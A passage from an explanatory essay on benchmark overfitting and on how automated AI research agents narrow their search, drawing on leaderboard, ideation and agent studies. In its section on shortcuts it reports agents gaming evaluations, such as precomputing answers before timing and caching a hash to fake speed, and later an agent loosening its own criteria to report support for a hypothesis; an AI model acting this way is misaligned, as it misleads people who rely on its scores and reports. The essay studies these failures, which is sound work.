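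They found similar disagreement among 32 vision models on a suite of 19 tasks. The suite groups its tasks into ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the layout of scenes, and a different model came first in each group. Some of these differences in ranking may be due to chance, because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. But on a few tasks, the models that did well tended to do badly overall, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

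The choice of tasks can favour a whole family of methods. In GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers can compare two texts word by word, which suits them to these tasks. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on different designs. They also found that all the widely cited papers on improving transformer language models used GLUE.

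This is closer to the worry about narrowing than anything in the tuning studies. A method could improve on GLUE without luck or unfair tuning, and the improvement might still reflect which tasks GLUE's designers happened to include. But Transformers went on to do well at many other tasks, so their GLUE scores were not misleading about their promise, though the choice of tasks may have disadvantaged rival methods.

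### New test sets for old models

The best evidence that leaderboard gains were real comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their networks against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. Statisticians had long warned against this, and in theory repeated testing can lead to large errors. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran many older and newer models on the new sets.

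Every model did worse on the new images. According to *Datasets*, the drop was about as large as the progress of the previous five years. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because their new images differed slightly from the old ones despite their care, rather than because of overfitting. Overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, since their designers had the most information about the old test images, but on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less.

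So the exact scores meant little outside the original test, but the improvements were real. The drop is also a good argument for shared benchmarks. If a careful attempt to copy a test set can shift scores by five years' worth of progress, laboratories that each collected their own images could not have known whether a higher score came from a better method or an easier dataset.

Contests on Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, provide similar evidence. Kaggle uses one secret test set for the public leaderboard and another to decide the winner, so entrants who overfit to the leaderboard should do worse in the final ranking. Liao and colleagues report that a study of more than 100 contests in which programs sort items into categories found little or no overfitting. Contests to predict a quantity, such as a price, may be more prone to overfitting.

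The order of models also held under larger changes. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But these designs had mostly earned their reputation on ImageNet. The comparison would not have included an approach that researchers dropped because it did badly there.

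A model's ranking on one task does not always carry over to another. Liao and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to be better at reading the scans, although training on ImageNet first did help.

The ImageNet and metric learning results are compatible because they answer different questions. Testing on new data can show that one trained system is better than another without showing why. The system in the 2017 metric learning paper would probably have beaten its rivals on new photographs too, because it had a better network. It was therefore the right choice for anyone who wanted to search photographs, but a researcher who took its score as a reason to work on its new training rule could have wasted a year.

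### Why heavy reuse did so little harm

One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that researchers publish a result only if it clearly beats the record. *Datasets* compares this with the Ladder, a method Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for running a leaderboard. The Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old record. If the record is 80% and the margin is one point, the Ladder reports 80% for an entry that scores 80.6%. The entry's designer cannot tell whether the latest change helped slightly or hurt, so making many small changes reveals little about the test questions. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays accurate.

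Publication can work like this between laboratories, because they don't hear about each other's failed attempts. It works less well inside a laboratory that has the test data, where researchers can see every score, so something else must have helped to protect ImageNet.

Similarity between models is a plausible explanation. Mania and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that modern image classifiers make very similar predictions and that, both in theory and in experiments, this allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it. If two models agree on nearly every image, only the few remaining images can separate them by luck, which is also why the lucky gain shrinks in the table above. Testing a hundred near-copies therefore carries much less risk of a large lucky gain than testing a hundred unrelated models.

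One model can be much more accurate than another even if they agree on most images. If they agree on 85% of images, their accuracy can differ by as much as 15 points, provided one of them is right on every image where they disagree. The total improvement on ImageNet from AlexNet to the best model of 2019 was about 17 points, counting a model as correct if the right answer was among its first five guesses.

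Narrow research may therefore have made leaderboards more trustworthy. If researchers had tried a much wider range of methods on the same test images, more of the records would have been due to luck, and researchers would have needed larger or newer test sets. This complicates any plan to widen the search without changing the tests, such as having automated research agents try thousands of unusual ideas against one metric that guides their search.

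But similarity protects only against chance. If every model relies on the same shortcut, their ranking could be stable on new data of the same kind while all of them are useless for the real purpose. Liao and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which programs seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the training images of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the programs had learned to detect the tube. They did much worse on patients who had not yet been treated, the ones doctors need help with.

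### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Language models brought back the problem of unreported attempts. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw any scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

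The best-of-ten problem applies here too, but with 27 versions. If 27 equally good models took the 1,000-question test and agreed on 85% of the answers, picking the best would add 1.7 points by luck. This figure does not carry over directly to the Arena, which uses votes instead of questions. Meta's versions presumably also differed in quality, and it makes sense for a company to release the one people prefer. The problem is that readers see one version's score without knowing that there were 26 others.

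Data from the Arena also gave some companies an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, even limited extra training data from the Arena improved results on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, by up to 112%, which is slightly more than doubling them.

The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said any developer was welcome to submit more models. Open submission answers a complaint about unequal access, but it would not make the scores more accurate. If every company tested 27 versions and published only the best, all the scores would be too high, and a company that could not afford so many attempts would still be at a disadvantage.

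Singh and colleagues conclude that developers were overfitting to the Arena instead of improving their models in general. The ArenaHard experiment does not settle this, since a model that has learned from people's questions may have become better at answering them. Whether that counts as progress depends on what the Arena is supposed to measure.

### What a language-model score measures

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of these definitions were open to dispute, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks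 used complete real-world tasks.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows that people can draw too strong a conclusion from a good test. Its creators wrote new problems, had people check them and reported how much the results varied between runs. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less sure that it measures logical reasoning as a whole. They also cite evidence that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

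The source of a benchmark's questions can also matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Their figures are somewhat rough, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately well and because the review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, a finding that depends less on judgement. Nearly all the benchmarks dated from 2020 or later, and most from the last few years up to 2024, so the warnings about luck had evidently not changed the usual practice.

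Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In the earlier essay, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, since exact scores do not carry over even to similar datasets.

Because language models differ in how much test-like material they have seen, he proposes training them all on the same examples of the task before comparing them. He likens this to letting all students prepare for an exam, so that the result depends less on who happened to have studied. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would measure how well models do after this training, and many people use them without it. Outsiders also cannot apply the method to a model unless its developer lets them train it.

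Repeating an experiment also does not help when a task is too hard for people to mark. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, but these graders tend to give their own answers higher marks. Researchers can correct for this by having people mark a sample. Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers that people mark.

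## Experiments with automated research agents: what they try when told to raise a score

Experimenters can log every change an automated research agent makes, including the failures, and rerun the agent from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a field of human researchers. In theory, agents could explore more widely than people do because each attempt costs little, and these logs show what agents do in practice. Most of the experiments, however, are limited to small tasks that a computer can score within hours.

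### What the best programs contained

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven leading language models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a search engine, writing faster code for graphics chips and fine-tuning a small model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor program and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. An automatic test gave the finished program a score from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

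Li and colleagues then took the best of the three attempts for each model and task, 252 programs in all. They used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to sort the programs by how they worked.

| Kind of solution | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques stacked together | A standard search index plus about a dozen known ways to speed it up | 111 | 44% |
| Exploiting the evaluation | Working out the answers before the clock starts | 16 | 6% |
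| Novel approach | Predicting the next frame of a video by tracking how things move and shifting the last frame to match | 3 | 1% |
| Everything else | One textbook algorithm, new settings or different training data | 122 | 48% |

Besides the video program, the novel solutions were a circuit that compares numbers without using spare bits and a way to disable an image classifier by changing a few critical bits in its memory. All three used only familiar techniques, but applied them in ways that the standard approach to the task would not suggest. They came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had the highest best-of-three scores, produced none of them, but three cases are too few to show how originality relates to skill.

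The strict sorting rules required the judging model to classify doubtful cases as conventional. People then checked only the solutions the model had labeled novel, so they could reject false claims of novelty but not find novel solutions the model had missed. A combination of known techniques never counted as novel, however many it included. AlexNet might have failed this test, because its design was close to that of a network from 1989.

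Nobody scored human work for novelty in the same way, although Li and colleagues had an expert's solution to every task. An engineer with a few hours to speed up a search engine would probably also build the standard index and then add known improvements. If 1% of the experts' solutions were also novel, the agents would be no more conventional than the experts.

The tasks also rewarded only the score. An agent had no reason to try a strange method when many standard ones would work, and Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of each three attempts, so a novel program that scored badly would not appear in the table. The figures show that agents under these instructions mostly do competent, standard engineering, but are weak evidence about what agents would do if asked to be original.

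The agents also made fewer attempts than people assume when they argue that agents will search more widely because each attempt takes little effort. Although the agents were told to keep improving their programs until time ran out, the seven models produced on average only 2.5 to 16 scored versions per run, not counting changes they tested in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at the low end, with too few versions for a wide search, and its first scored version already achieved 84% of its eventual best score.

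### Shortcuts and lucky scores

In the 16 solutions that exploited the evaluation, the agents raised the score without doing the task as intended. One task was to calculate, for a million pairs of strings, how many single-character changes it takes to turn one string into the other. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how the test generated its pairs, calculated every answer before the timing began, and then looked the answers up. GPT-5.5 produced 8 of the 16 exploits, which made up 22% of its 36 best solutions.

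Models can also carry shortcuts from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". When it later had to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, it stored the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on the 0-to-1 scale, although the function ran no faster.

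These shortcuts are unconventional, which complicates the hope that agents will try more strange ideas than people do. An agent encouraged to look for unusual ways to raise a score may just find more flaws in the test, much as robots rewarded for novelty could wander out of the open maze.

Agents can also waste effort chasing lucky scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to choose training examples that would make a small model better at following instructions. According to its notes, which Li and colleagues reprint, it tested its second selection on only 50 questions. After training on those examples, the small model scored 52%, compared with 48% without the training. The standard error for 50 questions is about seven percentage points, so the difference was within sampling error, but the agent spent six more rounds trying to match or beat the result. When it finally used all 541 questions, the untrained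 model scored 47.3%, and none of the agent's selections did better.

The agent could have avoided this mistake by using the full test from the start. Human researchers often make the same mistake but rarely document it as clearly.

### Different lines of code, the same idea

The most detailed evidence of narrowing within a single run comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*. They studied autoresearch, a short program that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It runs the basic loop of editing training code, testing it and keeping only improvements. He and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.7 and gave the agent four tasks:

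| Task | In-loop metric | Tests the agent could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: train a small language model from scratch | Error in predicting similar web text | The same kind of error on two other collections of text |
| Instructions: train a model to follow requests | How often a judge prefers its answers to fixed ones | General knowledge; following exact instructions |
| Reasoning: train a model on school mathematics | Correct answers to similar problems | School science; harder mathematics |
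| Prompts: improve the instructions given to a fixed model | Correct answers to easy science questions | Harder science questions; common-sense questions |

They measured the variety of the edits in several ways. For variety of code, they compared the 20 most recent accepted edits in pairs and counted the characters that would have to change to turn one edit into the other, relative to their length. For variety of intent, they took a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose, used a program to group the descriptions by meaning, and counted the groups that had recently gained a member.

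The variety of code hardly changed over 500 rounds, but the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%. The agent kept editing different lines for the same few purposes.

In one pretraining run, early edits replaced a type of layer in the network and doubled the length of the training passages. By round 200, 74% of accepted edits on this task adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) or related settings. At round 257 the agent lengthened the warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 240, and at round 289 it shortened the warm-up to 220.

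He and colleagues also sorted the edits into nine fixed categories, such as architecture, data and scheduling, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of recent accepted edits in category c. If all the edits fall in one category, H is 0. If they are spread equally over k categories, H is ln k, so e^H is the equivalent number of equally common categories. On the instruction task, H fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3.

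The result does not seem to depend on one way of measuring. Three people who labelled a sample of the edits by hand found almost the same fall. The narrowing also appeared with two other language models and with a different code-editing program.

He and his colleagues explain it as a feedback loop. Language models were trained on far more text about adjusting learning rates than about rarer changes, so they suggest those adjustments more often. Small adjustments are also more likely to produce a reliable gain, while changes to the design often make results worse at first. And because the agent is given a history of accepted edits, it tends to suggest similar ones.

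An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 60% of an agent's suggestions adjust settings and 40% change the design, and that the loop keeps 20% of the adjustments and 10% of the design changes. Adjustments then make up 75% of the edits it keeps. If each new round of suggestions follows the mix of edits kept in the previous round, adjustments make up 86% of the kept edits in the second round and 92% in the third. Their share rises even if a successful design change would improve the model much more than a successful adjustment.

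Narrowing is a problem only if it stops the agent from finding real improvements. A good engineer also settles on a design before fine-tuning it. Remembering earlier results can help too. When Li and colleagues erased an agent's notes and history halfway through a run but kept its program, the next version was worse on average for six of the seven models. They also found cases where the history kept an agent committed to a mistaken conclusion.

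### How much of the gain carried over

He and colleagues tested for real improvement by comparing the gain in the in-loop metric with the gain on tests the agent could not see. After 300 rounds, only 38% to 49% of the in-loop gain carried over, depending on the task.

They also ran a much simpler loop. It picked edits at random from a fixed list of 200 that the language model had written at the start, so it could not use earlier results to think of new ones. Its in-loop gains were only about half as large, but a much greater share of them carried over. Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate gain on the other tests:

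| Task | Ordinary loop | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (reduction in prediction error) | 0.142 × 0.41 = 0.058 | 0.073 × 0.78 = 0.057 |
| Instructions (percentage points) | 8.9 × 0.46 = 4.1 | 4.1 × 0.81 = 3.3 |
| Reasoning (percentage points) | 11.7 × 0.38 = 4.4 | 5.6 × 0.74 = 4.1 |
| Prompts (percentage points) | 9.4 × 0.49 = 4.6 | 5.0 × 0.79 = 4.0 |

On the other tests, the two loops did almost equally well. On reasoning, the ordinary loop's in-loop gain was 6.1 points larger than random editing's, but only about 0.3 points of the extra gain appeared on the other tests. On pretraining, almost none of it appeared there. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, since there were only three runs per task and the random loop's gains varied by one to two points from run to run.

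Learning from its results therefore roughly doubled the agent's gain in the score it was trying to raise, but added little to its gains on other tests. Anyone judging by the in-loop metric would have thought the ordinary loop far better.

Random selection keeps the edits varied but also adapts less to the score. Either difference could reduce overfitting, so this comparison does not prove that narrowing caused it. Narrowing probably contributed, though, because more of the gain carried over when He and colleagues steered the agent towards neglected kinds of edit, even without using any other test.

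The experiments also used models that are tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trial lasted at most five minutes. A design that improves results only after long training would have looked like a failure, so the set-up favoured small adjustments. He and colleagues repeated the instruction task once with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 44% of the gain carried over, about the same as before. In a single longer experiment of 1,000 rounds, the share carried over fell to 31% and the edits became even less varied. Neither check involved long training runs.

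A more basic objection is that the hidden tests partly measured other abilities. Training that helps a model with school mathematics may not help it with science, so a low figure could reflect specialisation instead of overfitting. He and colleagues tried to rule this out by applying edits whose value they already knew. Twelve improvements from published training recipes carried over at 93% on average, compared with 11% for eight edits designed to raise only the in-loop metric.

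This shows that the tests can detect a generally useful edit. But training recipes become popular because they are useful in many settings, so the check cannot distinguish a valuable specialised edit from a worthless one.

A further set of tests provides a better answer to the objection. For the reasoning task, He and colleagues used SVAMP, another collection of simple arithmetic word problems. SVAMP tests much the same skill as the in-loop metric, yet only 35% of the gain carried over, which specialisation in mathematics cannot easily explain.

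### Whether a wider search does better

If narrowing wastes effort, agents that search more widely should get better results. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing and running code, and differed only in how they searched. Each agent had 100 steps to improve an existing method on each of 18 machine learning tasks, such as making a model forget particular training data, and attempted every task three times.

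Autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, did almost as well as the best, The AI Scientist v2, which keeps several versions open and returns to the most promising. On hidden test data, Autoresearch improved scores by an average of 0.192 and The AI Scientist v2 by 0.193, where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. The other four agents, some of which used more complicated kinds of search, averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

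The agents' results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task about measuring privacy leaks, autoresearch improved the result by 0.575, while an agent that bred many competing versions improved it by 0.032. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, autoresearch improved the result by 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 by 0.113.

Zou and colleagues think following the score works well when many small changes help and stalls when few do, as it did in the hard maze.

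To test this idea, they built an agent that starts like autoresearch and branches out from several earlier versions once the score stops rising. It averaged 0.208, the best result of any agent. But they designed it after seeing how the other agents had done on these 18 tasks, then tested it on the same tasks. Its lead is also small compared with the variation between runs, so the explanation needs a test on new tasks.

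Trying a greater variety of programs did not appear to help. The number of distinct kinds of program an agent tried per step had a correlation of only 0.012 with its final result, on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that moved further from the starting program did slightly better (correlation 0.115), as did those that kept moving in a consistent direction.

These correlations are hard to interpret because they combine very different tasks. Every agent improved by at least 0.79 on the forgetting task, but none improved by more than 0.054 on a task about training with private data. Differences this large could easily hide a benefit of variety within each task when the tasks are combined.

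The gains in this study mostly held up on hidden data. For autoresearch, the improvements on visible data and on the hidden test differed by 0.033 on average, about a sixth of its total improvement. He and colleagues tested whether gains carried over to different tests, so their findings are compatible with this result. As with ImageNet, a method can do better on new data for the same task without doing better on a related task.

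### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them different

An agent can only try what its language model suggests, so some of the narrowing may begin before anything is scored. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them.

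A program then scored how similar in meaning each idea was to earlier ones and counted it as a duplicate if any score was above 0.8. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were left. The model repeated itself more as it went on, so its seemingly separate attempts were not independent, and asking for more ideas eventually added almost nothing.

Even so, experts rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues paid 49 language researchers to write one idea each. A program rewrote the human and AI ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

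Proposals can be rated highly for novelty even when many of them are duplicates. If a model gave the same unusual idea to a thousand researchers, each might find it original, but the field would have gained only one idea. Reviewers who judge proposals one at a time cannot notice the duplication.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues also split the reviewers into two groups and found that the groups agreed on which ideas were good or bad only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

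A smaller study found much less repetition. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one idea for each. With the same threshold for duplicates, 22 of the ideas were distinct. But a sample this small reveals little, because 24 ideas drawn at random from a pool of only 200 would include between 22 and 23 distinct ideas on average.

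Neither study counted duplicates in a comparable set of human ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, did compare the spread of AI ideas with that of human work. They gave agents groups of five related papers from 12 scientific fields and collected 219,655 ideas. To measure how spread out the ideas in each research area were, they used:

breadth = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

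The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, with an average breadth of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Combining different language models helped only slightly, since the average distance between two models' ideas was 0.570. The agents had been asked for novelty, and one was told to produce something "unlike anything seen before".

Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, but 90.4% proposed a new method. This resembles benchmark research, in which many people try new methods on the same problem. These agents had no benchmark score to raise, so their language models evidently tended to produce such ideas even without that incentive.

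A difference of 7.5% is modest, and writing style may explain some of it. Ideas written by the same language model can resemble one another in wording as well as content, while finished papers by different people vary in both. The starting material also matters, because Tang and Yang told agents to begin from five closely related papers, while human researchers could begin anywhere.

Four of the five language models were also fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose ideas were even less varied, with a breadth 11% below the human papers'. But its ideas were close in subject to papers cited about as often as later human work, which was not true of the smaller models. This result comes from only one model, and developers have since released stronger ones, but it suggests that better ideas need not be more varied.

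### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A novel idea is worth more if it works. In a follow-up to the study of 49 human writers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea that they had received at random, without choosing whether a person or a language model had written it. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed from the proposal to the finished work:

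| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas lost their lead. Their effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The human ideas now scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance. One reason for the fall is that reviewers can see the results of a finished project but have to guess those of a proposal.

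Even the novelty ratings fell, so counting proposals that look original would exaggerate how much AI widens research. But an average is a poor way to judge risky ideas, because it would be low even if one idea in twenty were a great success and the rest failed. The 43 projects are too few to tell whether AI ideas include such successes. The ideas also came from a model released in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of ideas from current models.

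### Agents with a question instead of a score

Later experiments gave agents more freedom. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) set agents to work on the questions behind two human research papers and gave them hundreds of hours of computing time on graphics chips. In trial runs, the agents had often settled on an approach too quickly, so the experimenters told them to explore for 48 hours before writing anything up. Another AI agent could end this period early if it judged that they had explored enough.

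The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon and did not really answer the research questions. They did produce a few minor findings that interested the original researchers. For example, researchers already knew that training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it misbehave more generally. The agents found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

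This suggests that an agent, like a person, can settle on an approach early instead of exploring, even with no leaderboard and plenty of computing time. Two case studies cannot show how common this is.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without further human help. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions, and AI reviewers may be poor judges of originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers pay more attention than experts to technical soundness and less to novelty.

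*Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 working systems and found that only 38% came with any description of how their developers tested whether the results were new.

The kind of research the coding agent produced also depended heavily on the one or two sentences telling it which area to work in. If that holds for other agents, a laboratory could get more varied research by giving its agents different starting instructions. But if many laboratories use similar instructions and the same language model, their agents may study similar questions.

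## Observations of AI in working research: faster progress and narrower topics

In the experiments with agents, somebody else usually chose the task. Published research shows what scientists do with AI when they pick their own problems. But these scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for signs of AI use in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained the language model BERT to recognise AI papers by their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Three experts then labelled each of 1,320 sample papers, and the model's F1 score against these labels was 0.875.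 An F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 if there are neither.

The program identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. AI papers are so rare that if the program had wrongly flagged just one in a thousand ordinary papers, those errors would make up about 41,000 of its finds, or 13%. It would also miss a paper by a chemist who used a chatbot to write code but didn't mention it in the abstract, a limit that Hao and colleagues acknowledge. The methods it found most often included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, so the study mainly covers scientists who analysed data with machine learning and provides little evidence about automated research agents.

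Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, so it is less likely that AI users were simply stronger scientists to begin with.

But some of the gap would appear even if AI made no difference. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, about 7% of scientists with ten papers would count as AI users, compared with 20% of those with thirty.

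The study measured the range of topics with a program that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. It drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the "diameter" of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six sciences, and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

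Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. Since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, science as a whole could cover as many topics as before, or more, if those papers added to other work instead of replacing it.

Papers that share any method may look alike. Two abstracts that describe training a neural network have words in common even if one is about earthquakes and the other is about tumours. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other tool, such as an electron microscope, would show how much of the 4.63% is due to AI in particular.

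In the study, scientists' use of AI on a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity or funding priority, but it was higher where data were plentiful. Benchmarks also need plentiful data, so natural scientists who use AI may be drawn to the same kind of problem as machine learning researchers, even without a leaderboard. Hao and colleagues worry that questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, will lose attention.

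They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign that many scientists work from the same popular result without building on each other's work. But papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, which does not suggest that AI work narrows later research.

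As evidence of duplicated work, they report that the closest pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much closer together than the closest pairs that did. This evidence is weak because there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer by chance.

Lotfi and colleagues cite the study in their case against benchmark culture, but the study left out computer science and mathematics, so it cannot show whether benchmarks narrowed machine learning. Hao and colleagues also concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

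Other counts of the literature give mixed results. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, studied 4.9 million publications that mention at least one of 255 machine learning techniques. At least one of these publications appeared in 98.6% of the research topics in their database. In health and social science, techniques designed for accurate prediction were displacing those designed to explain, such as linear regression. Koch and Peterson describe a similar preference for accuracy in machine learning. Méndez Isla and colleagues also cite one study that links AI use to more novelty, and another that finds AI is making research more like computer science.

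### Many methods for one question

A study of coding agents in social science found more variety, at least in methods. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had independently analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same question and data to two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs and no score to raise. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random:

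| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statistical models per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Typical overlap between two models | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest group of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Used the 13 countries of an earlier well-known study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The overlap is the number of design choices that two models share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each model involves ten choices, an overlap of 0.45 means the two share about six, and 0.70 means about eight.

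The figures only partly support Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex matched the variety of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. Claude Code tried three times as many models as the human teams, and its models were about as varied as theirs. Codex tried about as many models as the teams, but its models were much more alike. Both agents also tended to leave out some countries, although the choice of countries had caused many of the differences between the human teams' results.

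However, the agents used methods that no human plan mentioned. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, to see whether the result depended on any one of them. No agent model overlapped by more than 0.75 with any human model.

The two agents' models resembled each other (0.55) more than they resembled the human teams' models (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Adding such agents to a field of human teams could therefore make its methods more varied, but replacing most of the teams with agents could make them less varied.

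These results do not conflict with those of Hao and colleagues, because the experimenters had fixed the question and the data, and an agent can analyse one question in many ways without helping anyone find another. The results also do not show that agents search more widely when there is no score to raise, because the task was quite different from the engineering tasks on which novel solutions were rare.

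The lack of a score also made selective reporting possible. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to runs in which it did not set a rule in advance for what would count as support. At least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule supported the hypothesis. But if 18 runs supported it in total, at least six of the eight runs with a rule did too. A written rule evidently gave little protection, partly because in some runs Claude Code loosened its rule or chose a convenient one.

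### Faster progress in predicting text

If AI-assisted research were running into dead ends, progress should be slowing down. In two areas it has recently sped up a great deal.

One is pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result by the loss on text that they kept out of training:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to these tokens.

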